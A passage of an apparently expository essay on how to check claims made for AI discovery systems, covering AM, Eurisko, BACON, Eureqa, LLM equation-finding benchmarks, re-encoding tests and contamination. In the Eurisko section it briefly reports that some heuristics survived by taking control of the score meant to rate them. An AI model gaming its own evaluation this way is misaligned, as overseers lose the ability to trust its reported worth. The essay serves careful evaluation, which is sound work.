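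Other rules were too vague to rebuild. Rule 218 applies when two expressions are "structurally similar", and rule 129 replaces a value with a "very similar" one, but the thesis defines neither phrase. Lenat had also described some of the code as "hacks". When Ritchie and Hanna asked about these, he answered that they were about writing and testing tiny programs in Lisp, the language AM was written in, and had nothing to do with mathematics in particular. He also called this low-level work, which the thesis described least, a fundamental source of AM's power.

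The user may also have steered AM by naming concepts. Under rule 2, AM raises the priority of every task involving a concept the user has recently referred to. Renaming a collection of T's "Numbers" arguably counts as referring to it, but the code would have to be checked to see whether AM treated it that way. Ritchie and Hanna concluded that much of the real discovery might lie in procedures that Lenat had not explained.

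Lenat's chapters are inconsistent about how much help AM had. According to *Results*, AM received "no help from the user". *Evaluating AM* (1978), the next chapter, describes all the reported discoveries as coming from "totally unguided runs". Yet the task list shows that a user supplied algorithms for square roots, the inverse of TIMES and Divisors. Lenat may have meant only that nobody told AM which direction to take. On that reading, a faster algorithm doesn't undermine the claim as long as it computes the same thing as the slow one.

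AM may not have reached Divisors without help. In step 6, the bags contain only numbers greater than 1, so merging the bags for 12 gives 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and a prime such as 7 gets one divisor instead of two. But in step 8 the primes have two. Something between those steps added 1 to the list, and that is where the user's algorithm comes in. Lenat may also have summarised the definition loosely. Even without the 1, AM could still have reached the primes as the numbers with a single divisor, so the discrepancy doesn't invalidate the discovery. But a reader can find it by working through the steps by hand, and it shows that the claim of "no help" needs checking.

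The name "Goldbach's conjecture" has a similar problem. Goldbach conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In the task list, AM takes the bags of numbers that add up to an even number, keeps those made only of primes, and finds that at least one always remains. The list puts no limit on the size of a bag, and without a limit the result is trivial, because every even number is a sum of 2s (8 is 2+2+2+2). A nearby footnote mentions sums of two primes, so the list may leave out a restriction that AM really used. If AM used no such restriction, the user supplied Goldbach's conjecture by giving its name to the trivial result.

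### Lenat and Brown's reply

Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in the same issue of the journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They attributed some of the complaints to misreading but accepted that others were real inconsistencies. AM had changed daily while Lenat was writing the thesis, partly because the computer kept running out of memory. They conceded that the thesis never explained precisely how AM decided that something happened "not very often" or that two concepts were related. Turning large pieces of code into short English phrases had also left out many exceptions. They agreed that Lenat should have provided the code.

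Lenat and Brown defended the vague terms by saying that the code behind them was trivial, but they also saw why this defence is weaker than it sounds. A line or two of Lisp can stand in for an idea as subtle as similarity only if the subject is unusually regular. They wrote that these primitives "embody a large amount of heuristic knowledge", and that in writing them they had exploited, or partly encoded, the structure of elementary mathematics. Some of the knowledge was therefore in neither the 115 concepts nor the 250 rules, and so it was missing from any list of what AM had been given.

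They also had a new explanation for AM's success, the close fit between Lisp and mathematics. The first two steps towards the primes illustrate this. Under a simplified Lisp definition of equality, two empty lists are equal, an empty list never equals a non-empty one, and two non-empty lists are equal if their first elements are equal and the remainders of the lists are equal. Deleting the condition about first elements leaves a test for equal length. Deleting the condition about remainders leaves a test for having the same first element, another generalisation that AM produced. In both cases, a crude edit to a short program gives a meaningful idea. When Lenat later tried the same kind of edits on heuristics written in Lisp, the results were almost always useless.

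*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on open-ended AI systems, concludes more harshly that much of AM's apparent productivity was an artifact of this encoding. That is fair for numbers and primes, which Lenat already knew when he chose the representation. In a footnote to *Evaluating AM*, he warned that if the author knows an idea, his heuristics "might unconsciously encode a path" to it.

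By that standard, AM's best result instead concerns numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat didn't know of any work on them and thought exploring them was a waste of time. AM factored them into primes and found a regularity, from which Lenat developed a small theory. He later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity. So the idea wasn't new, but Lenat can't have aimed the program at it. The theory was his, though, and he wrote that a human developer had brought all of AM's very best examples to fruition.

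### Haase on the step to numbers

Ken Haase, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko to understand them. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he argues that a discovery program keeps going only if it can build further concepts from its new ones, a property he calls closure.

Lenat described Canonize, the operation in step 3, as a general operation that takes any two suitable tests and looks for a standard form. Haase found that it could recognise only a handful of cases, all based on simple changes to lists such as adding, deleting or reordering elements. It could not work on its own output, a bag of identical T's, because no structure was left. AM used Canonize once, to get from lists to numbers. In the program, the result was just a special kind of bag, and Lenat made the connection with counting when he named it.

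A designer who knew where the program ought to go might well write a rule that looks general but works only once, at the most celebrated step. An honest attempt at a general rule could also turn out that narrow. The two cases look the same in the log, but the code shows how general the rule was, and how much credit the program deserves depends on that.

Haase's account also shows why a log should record which rule fired. He writes that AM found primes with a rule for overlapping categories, after finding that some factorisations, but not most, were pairs. Lenat's overview illustrates the discovery with a rule about extreme cases, which picks out numbers with as few divisors as possible. In the task list, AM sorts numbers by how many divisors they have. All three accounts could be true, since AM was run many times, but each attributes the discovery to a different rule of Lenat's.

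### Was the space already full of interesting concepts?

By 1987 Lenat had published three explanations of AM's success and eventual failure: its heuristics, the fit with Lisp, and, in a paper with Edward Feigenbaum, how much common knowledge a program has. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained that nobody had tested any of them. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to the AI Digest mailing list on 21 October that year, Dietterich (1987) proposed a fourth explanation, that AM's operations for making new concepts generated a space already dense in interesting mathematics.

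If he was right, the heuristics were mostly a convenience. A blind search would need more computation, but the extra computation would grow moderately with depth instead of multiplying at every step. Lisp would matter little too, because AM rarely edited the inside of a definition. The task list supports him on that last point. Of the eight steps to the primes, only the second clearly depends on such an edit, while most of the others combine or restrict whole concepts. But that edit was indispensable. When Lenat removed Equality from the starting concepts, AM never reached numbers.

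We can illustrate "dense" by counting the results of applying three of AM's operations to addition and multiplication: using the same number for both inputs, repeating the arithmetic operation, and running it backwards.

| Starting point | Same input twice | Repeat | Run backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Doubling | Multiplication | Ways to split a number into a sum |
| Multiplication | Squaring | Exponentiation | Ways to factor a number |

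All six results are familiar mathematics, even with no heuristics to choose among them. Other parts of the space are much less interesting. AM also combined Equal with the operation that inserts an element into a set, which produced an operation that Lenat thought should have stayed unknown. It takes two things and a set, tests whether the two things are equal, and inserts the answer, true or false, into the set.

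A fair test has to sample the whole space. A computer would pick starting concepts and operations at random, discard combinations that make no sense, and build on the results until it had 200 new concepts at about the same depths as AM's. Someone would then remove the names, mix these concepts with AM's, and ask mathematicians to mark the significant ones without knowing which list each came from. According to *Evaluating AM*, the program defined about 200 concepts, about two dozen of them significant. The other two rows below are invented.

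| Source of concepts | Concepts judged | Significant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM, by Lenat's own count | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Random sample, dense space | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Random sample, sparse space | 200 | 2 | 1% |

In the dense case, chance often produces a gap larger than two percentage points between samples of this size, so the test would show no benefit from the heuristics. In the sparse case, the heuristics would have improved the yield twelvefold. The evaluator should also report the share at each depth, because blind search may do well one step from the starting concepts and find almost nothing five steps away, where the primes are.

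Nobody seems to have run this test on AM, but there is partial evidence. Dietterich cites Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who applied a set of operators by brute force and obtained addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and several other operations. This shows that a program can reach a good deal of arithmetic without heuristics. However, Dietterich does not list primes among the results, and Shen developed his operators after AM's discoveries had become famous, so he knew what they ought to produce.

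Lenat's own experiments, described in *Results*, give mixed evidence. When he made AM choose at random among the top 20 tasks, each major discovery took only about three times as much computing time. Starting every concept with the same worth also slowed AM by a factor of about three. He then combined the two changes in a more extreme form, keeping every task AM had ever proposed and choosing among all of them at random. AM slowed down by at least a couple of orders of magnitude, and Lenat judged that its intelligence had "totally collapsed". This result seems to count against Dietterich, although he had predicted that blind search would be slower, and a single figure can't show how computing time grows with depth. Heuristics still proposed the tasks in all three experiments, so none of them tested a truly blind search.

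On this evidence, Lenat's choice of starting concepts and operations accounts for much of AM's success with arithmetic, and the heuristics mainly made the search feasible. It is still unclear how much the heuristics contributed to discoveries further from AM's starting concepts, such as its highly divisible numbers.

### Eurisko and the Traveller tournaments

Lenat built Eurisko to overcome what he then saw as AM's main limitation, its inability to invent new heuristics. Eurisko treated heuristics as concepts and could revise them, including the ones used to judge what was worth pursuing. This allowed some heuristics to survive by taking control of the score meant to rate them, a drawback that *Beyond Fixed Representations* describes.

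Eurisko became famous through the Traveller tournaments, in which each entrant designed a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget and a long set of rules, and the fleets then fought. Lenat entered fleets he had developed with Eurisko and won the US championship in 1981. He won again in 1982, although the organisers had changed the rules.

In *EURISKO*, Lenat credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to the program, and thought that neither could have won alone. Eurisko fought simulated battles and produced design ideas. About every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He was thus steering the program as it ran, with enough understanding of the game to see which ideas were promising.

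The disclosure is unusually frank, but nobody can check the percentages because they don't correspond to any count of ideas, edits or hours. A dated list of the heuristics that Lenat deleted would be more useful, because someone could rerun the program with those heuristics left in and enter the resulting fleet in simulated battles. Others also tend to leave out his division of credit when they tell the story. The programmer who recovered the code, for example, introduces AM and Eurisko as programs that made discoveries autonomously.

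### What the recovered code can settle

For decades, few people outside Stanford could examine either program. Lenat kept Eurisko's code to himself, and when people later asked, he said he had no copy of either program. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, observed that despite the excitement about AM, very little research had built on it, and asked why its behaviour was so hard to replicate.

The files were in an archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory computer, protected by a password until Lenat died in 2023. That November, a programmer known as White_Flame searched the archive for file names that Lenat had printed in his thesis, and reports finding AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Another user has since run Eurisko "with almost no changes" on a revived version of Interlisp, the Lisp dialect Lenat used.

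An evaluator can now look up what "structurally similar" means in AM, see whether renaming a concept raises its priority, and read the code for Canonize. The archive also holds an appendix to the thesis, *Traces of AM in Action*, with both a "nice" trace of AM's tasks and an "unadulterated" one. Comparing the two traces would show what Lenat tidied up for his readers.

It is less certain that the surviving AM is the one in the thesis. In the notes to the release, *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, White_Flame points out that one of the main files in the thesis has since become two, and that the file of concepts, CON6, is much newer than the rest. A failure to get primes from this mixture of versions would therefore not refute Lenat, and a success might be due to a later improvement. Older versions of CON6 are still in the archive. Stanford's library also has a printout, catalogued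 as *AM coding in Interlisp* (Lenat, 1975), from December 1975, seven months before the thesis. Comparing the printout with the files would show which rules Lenat added as he learned what AM could do.

The Traveller wins will be harder to reproduce. Getting Eurisko to run doesn't ensure that it will design a winning fleet, and its files are less clearly sorted than AM's. To repeat the 1981 result, someone would need the heuristics from that summer and a record of Lenat's interventions. Without that record, a rerun could still show what Eurisko does without human pruning, which is a better test of the program's contribution than repeating the 1981 result.

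Rebuilding a program from its description is another way to check the description. Haase first built a version that closely followed Lenat's account of AM and Eurisko, then abandoned it for his own design, Cyrano, which replaces Canonize with a more general operation. A program in Prolog, another AI language, is also described as a reimplementation of AM. More recent work changes the part that Ritchie and Hanna found most obscure. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) presents a system in which a large language model writes short programs that score how interesting a concept is. Earlier researchers had coded such measures by hand. People can read these scoring programs, which is an improvement on AM. But a language model's training data includes material about prime numbers, so the designer's knowledge may now come in through that data.

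### Questions to put to a code release

These questions apply to a modern system as much as to AM. In a system built on a language model, the prompts and the harness count as code.

- Is this the version that produced the result? Ask for the date of every file and the exact version of every model. OpenAI replaced its model partway through the Navier–Stokes run, so one version number would not be enough there.
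- Does it reach the result from the stated starting point with nobody at the keyboard? If it stops to ask for an algorithm, the developers should say who answered and what they typed.
- Which rules or prompts were active at the decisive step, and how often did they help elsewhere? One that worked only once may contain the answer.
- What do the paper's vague words become in the code? "We keep promising candidates" could mean a numerical threshold, a question to another model or a researcher reading a list over coffee.
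- Where can a person change the course of a run? Besides obvious commands, look for folders that staff edit between runs and for settings that changed after a failure.
- Does the output match its name? Work out a small case by hand from the program's own definition, as with the divisors of 12.
- Is the published log the raw one? If not, ask for the raw log of the same run and a list of the edits.
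- How good are random candidates from the same space? If the developers have never looked, a blind comparison of 200 random candidates with 200 of the system's own is a cheap place to start.

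## Changing the representation: programs that find equations

Even a complete code release may not show how much a program's success depends on the form of its data. A re-encoding test can help. Someone who doesn't know the answer chooses a new representation of the same problem, and the system runs again. If the system still succeeds, it didn't need the original representation. If it fails, the designers may have supplied part of the answer when they chose the original variables.

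Programs that find equations suit this test because their input is usually a table of numbers, which a person can rewrite in other units or coordinates within minutes. The law stays the same, so anyone can translate the new equation back and compare it with the old one.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to its period, P, the time it takes to go round. The ratio D³/P² is the same for every planet. BACON, which Pat Langley began in the 1970s and developed with Herbert Simon and others, finds laws of this kind by checking how columns of numbers rise and fall. Three rules are enough here:

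- If a quantity is constant, propose it as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, try their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, try their product. This rule is already in the first paper on the program, Langley's *BACON* (1977).

The table below applies them to the real planets. The distances, in multiples of the Earth's, are the ones Kepler used in 1618, as listed by Heeffer in *Models of Scientific Discovery*. The periods are modern values in years.

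| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.388 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.006 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.003 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.200 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 0.999 |
| Saturn | 9.510 | 29.457 | 0.32 | 3.07 | 0.991 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those and gets D³/P², which varies by less than 2% across the six planets.

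The first version to find the law, BACON.1, had an easier table of three invented planets at distances 1, 4 and 9 with periods 1, 8 and 27. Langley and his colleagues said openly that they had contrived the numbers to fit. Heeffer points out that the formula P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 3/5 fits the numbers just as well. He thinks BACON.1 missed it because its designers had set up its rules to find Kepler's law.

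That goes too far. Some quadratic formula passes through any three such points, and this one gives the real Mercury a negative period. A later version also found Ohm's law and Coulomb's law using similar rules, so the rules weren't made for Kepler's law alone. But they favour laws that are products of powers, and the designers knew that Kepler's law has this form.

### Extra columns, noise and other coordinates

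Suppose someone adds a column that has nothing to do with the orbits, such as the number of letters in each planet's name. BACON's rules act only on a steady rise or fall. Six unrelated numbers, all different, rise or fall steadily with distance about once in 360 tries, so most irrelevant columns would not trigger a rule. With only three planets, the chance is one in three, so a hundred irrelevant columns would produce about 33 false trends, and BACON.1 would have had to search through them. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) describes a version that can discover and ignore irrelevant variables.

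Because measurements are noisy, the designer has to decide how much a column can vary and still count as constant. The 1977 program couldn't handle noise, and with a tolerance of zero it would have passed over the correct column in the table above. A tolerance of 2% accepts that column. A tolerance of 20% would also accept D/P if the table held only Venus, Earth and Mars. A designer who knows the right answer can easily pick a tolerance that makes the program stop at the correct column.

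Modern programs are sensitive to noise too. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) reports tests on 133 systems with known equations. PySR, a widely used equation finder, recovered the exact form in 78.3% of cases with 1% noise and 44.7% with 30% noise. A method that considers only formulas with consistent units and the right symmetries fell from 96.2% to 64.8%. The second method did better at both noise levels, but people supplied the symmetries.

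The choice of coordinates can make the problem trivial or impossible:

| Columns in the table | What the three rules build | Steps to the law |
|---|---|---|
| Distance D and period P | D/P, D²/P, D³/P² | 3 |
| Distance D and daily angle s | Ds, D²s, D³s² | 3 |
| Logarithms of D and P | log P ÷ log D, which is about 1.5 | 1 |
| Distance beyond Mercury's orbit, and P | No constant | Never |

BACON.3 used the second encoding, in which s is the angle a planet moves through in a day. The period is 360/s days, so the table contains the same information and the search is just as long. Taking logarithms shortens the search to one step, but only in units that make the Earth's distance and period both 1. In the last row, every distance has had 0.388 subtracted from it. The law still holds, but these rules can't express it, because Mercury's entry becomes zero and any product containing that column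 is then zero for Mercury but not for the other planets.

BACON.4's rediscovery of the law of refraction depended heavily on its designers' choice of coordinates. When light passes from air into water, the sines of the angles at which it arrives and continues have a fixed ratio. BACON.4 had no rules for trigonometry, and Langley and his colleagues wrote that they "simply told the system to examine the sines". It could then find the law by dividing one sine by the other. It would have failed with the angles themselves, because their ratio rises from about 1.36 when light arrives at 30 degrees to 1.48 at 60.

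The input table, as Heeffer reproduces it, also has the ratio upside down, and three of its nine rows contain a sine greater than 1, which is impossible for a real angle. Someone must have calculated these numbers from the law instead of measuring them. Heeffer then tried the data that scholars had for centuries, Ptolemy's second-century table of angles. Ptolemy or a later editor had smoothed the numbers so that the steps between them shrink by half a degree each time. The table therefore fits a quadratic formula perfectly, and a program given it would have found that formula.

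### The charge of hindsight

In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that a large part of thinking consists of turning raw data into an organised picture of a situation, and that AI programs skipped this part by starting from representations their programmers had written by hand. BACON was one of their main examples. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, but BACON's designers used hindsight to give it only one distance and one period for each planet.

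Kepler's career gives this some support. In 1595 he tried to explain the spacing of the orbits with five regular solids nested inside one another, and in 1599 he calculated the orbits' sizes from musical proportions. BACON would not have found the third law if it had been given a table of musical intervals instead of the planets' distances and periods.

But Kepler needed more than the right columns. According to Heeffer, he had the necessary data for seventeen years. He thought of the law on 8 March 1618, rejected it after a faulty calculation and came back to it on 15 May. So part of the difficulty was knowing what kind of relation to look for. BACON's rules supplied that too, by limiting the search to products and ratios.

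Simon held that discovery needs no special theory. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, he argued that scientists make discoveries by the same processes people use to solve any problem, including when they formulate problems and invent representations. On this view, choosing the columns is one more search, which another program could carry out. Battleday and Gershman object that Simon described only how to search through hypotheses once someone has supplied the problem and its basic concepts. They think scientists go back and forth between formulating a problem and solving it, and often find halfway through that they are solving the wrong one.

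Simon may be right that a program could choose its own representation, but the critics are right that BACON didn't, and an evaluator only needs the second point.

Simon and Yulin Qin also tested people on the same task in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990). They gave 14 people the planetary distances and periods without saying what the numbers represented. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. This supports Simon's claim that ordinary problem solving can find the law from the table, and that BACON's search isn't very different from a person's. But it also supports his critics, because if four people out of 14 can do in a laboratory session what took Kepler years, the table must have removed much of the difficulty. Testing a second group with a dozen extra columns or with raw observations of the sky would have shown how much difficulty the table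 removed.

### Eureqa and the physics in its score

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published a program, later known as Eureqa, that took motion-tracking data from springs and pendulums and searched for formulas. They wrote that it had found laws of motion "without any prior knowledge about physics". These laws included Hamiltonians and Lagrangians, formulas from which one can derive how a system moves. In simple cases the Hamiltonian is the total energy, and the Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy.

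Eureqa searched for quantities that stay constant during the motion. Many of these are useless, such as sin²θ + cos²θ, which equals 1 for any θ. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored each formula on whether it predicted how the variables change relative to one another.

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, found that the published score can't distinguish between formulas. For a formula f and two measured variables x and y, it uses these quantities:

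δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy)

δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx)

Here ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes when only x changes, and dx/dy is the measured change in x per unit change in y. The score is computed by dividing the first line by the second, and f scores well if this ratio is close to dx/dy. But the first line equals the second multiplied by dx/dy, so the ratio is dx/dy for every formula, wherever the division is possible.

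For example, suppose x is changing twice as fast as y. For f = x + 3y, the two quantities are 5 and 2.5, so their ratio is 2. For f = 5x + y, they are 11 and 5.5, and the ratio is again 2. Every formula gives this ratio and so gets a perfect score. *Science* rejected the comment, but the algebra is easy to check. The program must therefore have used a different score from the one in the paper. Ritchie and Hanna suspected the same kind of mismatch in AM.

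Hillar and Sommer then worked out what the real score probably was. They inferred it from the version for two variables, which does work. If x is a position, v its velocity and a its acceleration, a formula does well when

(∂f/∂v) ÷ (∂f/∂x) ± v/a is close to zero.

With the plus sign, this becomes v(∂f/∂x) + a(∂f/∂v) = 0. For a weight of mass 1 on a spring, a = −ω²x and the energy is f = ½v² + ½ω²x². The first term is vω²x and the second is −ω²xv, so they cancel and the energy gets a perfect score.

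Hillar and Sommer argue that this condition follows from Hamilton's equations, the core of one formulation of mechanics, and that the score therefore had physics built in. The criticism is a little harsh for a single moving part, because the condition then means only that f doesn't change over time, which is calculus. Someone still had to decide that unchanging quantities were worth finding, however.

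The criticism is much stronger for systems with several moving parts. Suppose a spring joins two equal weights. Their total energy and total momentum are both constant. If the score compares only the position and velocity of the first weight, the terms cancel for the energy, but for the momentum they leave *a*, which isn't zero. Hamilton's equations guarantee that the energy's terms cancel for each part separately, but constancy alone does not. Such a score ranks the energy above the momentum because of a rule from mechanics.

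With the minus sign, the condition is a(∂f/∂v) = v(∂f/∂x). Substituting a simple Lagrangian, ½mv² − V(x), gives ma = −dV/dx, which is Newton's second law for a force that comes from a potential energy V. This works only when the kinetic energy has this simple form, which a double pendulum's doesn't. Schmidt and Lipson's program failed to find the double pendulum's Lagrangian, as one would expect if Hillar and Sommer guessed the score correctly.

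If the energy H satisfies the first condition, so do H², H³ and countless other functions of it. Hillar and Sommer suggest that another hidden choice, allowing only short formulas, led the program to H.

These problems don't invalidate the method. When Hillar and Sommer tried the repaired score on Schmidt and Lipson's own data for a spring, it peaked at the correct energy formula. They also proposed scores that explicitly include Hamilton's or Lagrange's equations. A program using such a score still has to find which terms and coefficients describe a particular system, and Eureqa was not given those. But the claim that Eureqa worked without prior knowledge of physics is wrong. It would be accurate to say that the program found the formulas for particular systems, given suitable variables and a score derived from mechanics.

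### Known equations in disguise

Equation finders built on language models have a further advantage, because a model given columns labelled "mass", "distance" and "force" may write down Newton's law without using the numbers. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) disguised known equations to test how much this matters.

LLM-SRBench takes 111 of its tasks from the 100 physics equations used to test AI Feynman. Each task makes one of an equation's inputs the output, so a table for finding the force between two bodies might become a table for finding one of the masses. The equation is solved for the new output by computer, and the description is rewritten to match. The benchmark keeps rearranged equations that are about as long as the originals and leaves out any that a model could solve without data. Another 128 tasks combine familiar terms from chemistry, biology, physics or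 materials science with invented ones.

The best method found the right form for 31.5% of the disguised equations. A model given only the descriptions found up to 7.2%, so some of that success may not have required the data. On the tasks with invented terms, the best published figure is 28.1%, for materials science alone. The best in chemistry was 11.1%, and no single method solved more than about 14% of all 128 tasks. The language models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, so these results are little evidence of what current systems can do.

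The comparison with the original equations is more lasting. Shojaee and colleagues found that the methods did considerably worse on disguised equations than on familiar ones of the same length, even among the shortest, so longer formulas can't explain the gap. But part of the gap may come from how the team selected equations. They removed disguised equations that a model could solve from the description but left such equations in the original set, which made the disguised set harder. A fairer comparison would pair each remaining disguised equation with the equation it was made from.

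Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 use newer models and change the law. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, first asked 14 models to write the published formula for each of 118 problems from the variable descriptions alone. All the models could do this for 11 problems, and none could for 46. The team then added new terms to each published formula, built a simulator of the altered law, and let the models choose experiments.

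| Problems | Found the published part | Found the whole altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Formula recalled by all models | 92% | 12–13% |
| Formula recalled by none | 61% | 12–13% |

Knowing the published formula helped the models find the part of an altered law that came from it, but not the whole law. GPT-6 found 42% of the altered laws overall and 39% of those whose published formula no model could recall, so it can evidently infer a good deal from data. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, every model found only the part from the published formula.

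*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop, using pairs of real laws and altered versions with the same inputs and outputs. Given results from four preset experiments, nine models found the exact law in 58.6% of runs for famous laws and in none for their altered versions. For laws from papers published between April and September 2026, they found it in 21.3% of runs for the real laws and 8.9% for the altered versions.

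The zero is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because four experiments are very few for working out an unfamiliar formula. The models therefore probably relied on memory for many of the famous laws, and any method without that memory might have failed on the altered ones. But when the models could choose their own experiments, the best one still found only 1.7% of the altered versions of the famous laws.

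The recent laws serve as a control. Altering the laws lowered success by about 12 percentage points for recent laws and by almost 59 for famous ones. If alteration makes both kinds of law harder to a similar degree, most of the drop for famous laws comes from familiarity. This estimate is rough, because a score can't fall below zero and natural laws may be easier to guess than altered ones.

### Hints in the hydrotope runs

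People who know the answers create the disguises in these benchmarks. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga, 2026) studies a real discovery, which was rerun before the answer was public. The discovery is the hydrotope, a formula for how strongly waves on deep water interact. It is hard to find because different polynomials apply in different frequency ranges, much as |x − y| equals x − y in one region and y − x in another. A person and an AI agent found it on 13 March 2026, using three main prompts over about an hour. The first prompt suggested a formula that works in one region, the second asked the agent to relax its assumptions, and the third asked it to guess a formula for the case that had failed.

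Zhou and colleagues then gave the problem to six agent set-ups under three prompts. The agents had a program that could calculate the exact answer for any chosen frequencies. One prompt included a true hint that different polynomials apply in different regions, and another included a false hint that a single ratio of polynomials covers all regions.

| Prompt | Complete formula | Nearly complete | One region only | Other |
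|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hint | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No hint | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| False hint | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If the true hint had made no difference, all four successes in the first two rows would have been in the first row about 3% of the time. But the prompts also gave different advice on how to test a formula, so the hint may not explain the whole difference.

These runs help divide credit for the original session between the person and the agent. Fifteen of the 18 runs found the one-region formula on their own, so the person's most impressive contribution, a correct formula in the first prompt, was probably unnecessary. The later prompts look more important, because four of the six runs without a hint stopped at the one-region formula, where the person had told the agent to go further.

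Agents can get past that point without human help, though. Zhou and colleagues set up two teams, each with one agent that directed two others and checked their work, and both teams found the complete formula without a hint. The teams used more computing than the single agents, so it is unclear whether the teamwork or the extra computing made the difference.

### How to run a re-encoding test

The person who re-encodes the problem should understand the subject but not know the result. Given the original question and the rawest data available, they decide what to measure, which coordinates to use and which columns to include. For a new result, a researcher in a neighbouring field is often suitable. For a famous result such as Kepler's law, which everyone in physics knows, it is better to fix a list of transformations in advance and have a computer pick from it at random. A second person, who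 knows the answer, should then confirm that the new data still determine it. They may reject an encoding that has lost information but shouldn't improve one.

Testing one new encoding isn't enough, because it may be unusually awkward or helpful, like the logarithms of the planetary data. Suppose a system can cope with four out of five reasonable encodings. A test with one encoding would make the system look dependent on the original encoding 20% of the time, but it would fail on three or more out of five only about 6% of the time. Five encodings from at least three people, with three runs of each, is a sensible minimum when runs take little compute. The evaluator also needs 15 new runs in the original encoding, because the published success may have been luck.

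If success drops, two more sets of runs help explain why. In one, the evaluator keeps the original numbers but replaces the variable names with letters, as Qin and Simon did. The arithmetic is then identical, so a drop can't come from harder notation. In the other, the system gets the new encoding and ten times as much computing. The table shows invented results, as successes out of 15.

| System | Original | Names removed | New encodings | New encodings, more computing | Likely explanation |
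|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 13 | 12 | 13 | The representation mattered little |
| B | 13 | 3 | 4 | 4 | The names helped the system recognise the problem |
| C | 13 | 12 | 4 | 12 | The new notation is harder, or the old one saved a long search |
| D | 13 | 12 | 0 | 1 | The original variables may have contained part of the answer |

For system B, the names may have triggered a memorised formula, but they may also have supplied background knowledge that a scientist would also have, such as the fact that a mass can't be negative. System C resembles the hydrotope agents, which found the formula without the hint once they worked in teams with more computing. The people who chose the original form saved the system some work, and a fair account of the discovery would mention that.

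System D is the most suspicious case, but its new encodings might be too hard. To find out, the evaluator can apply the same kind of change to a few comparable problems whose original variables were chosen by people who didn't know the answers. If the system also fails on those, the new encodings are probably too hard. If it succeeds on them and fails only on the celebrated result, the next step is to find out who chose that result's original variables, when, and what they already knew about the answer.

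## Checking whether the answer was already available to the system

Contamination means that the answer, or most of it, was already in the system's training data, prompt or search results. People can easily cause it by accident, for example by attaching a helpful paper or picking a problem that someone solved decades ago. A contaminated system may still pass a re-encoding test because it can recognise the problem in any notation.

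| Route | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model read a 2003 paper that solves the problem | Search the literature, with dates |
| Prompt and attached papers | The researchers attach their own earlier paper | Read the full prompt and every attachment |
| Search during the run | An agent opens a forum post that contains the proof | Read the search logs |
| A near-identical solved problem | An exam question asks the same thing in other words | Have an expert compare the two arguments |

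For the literature search, the evaluator needs to know when the answer first became public and when the training data end, including any later fine-tuning. The search should cover theses, patents, conference abstracts, forum posts and work in other languages. It won't find private material, such as the drafts in the dispute over Buckmaster's Codex sessions.

The full prompt is often much longer than the question someone typed, because the harness may add standing instructions, worked examples or notes from earlier sessions. Search logs should list the pages an agent opened as well as its queries. OpenAI's agents working on Navier–Stokes had a cached copy of the internet, so the useful log there would list the files each agent read.

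The finished paper is a poor substitute for the system's logs and code. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model look for flaws in research by automated systems, such as choosing which experiments to report based on their test scores. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. The study looked at flaws in method, but a borrowed answer is probably just as hard to spot in a polished paper.

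### The phage-tail hypothesis

In February 2025, Google's AI co-scientist became famous for matching an unpublished finding by microbiologists at Imperial College London. The BBC article *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reported that the hypothesis had not appeared anywhere else. That was true of the complete hypothesis, but much of it was already in print.

The finding concerns phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs make their own heads but no tails, yet they turn up in many species. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues discovered that the heads leave the cell without tails and then join loose tails from different phages, so they can enter different species. The experiments appeared later that year in *Chimeric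 infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, 2025).

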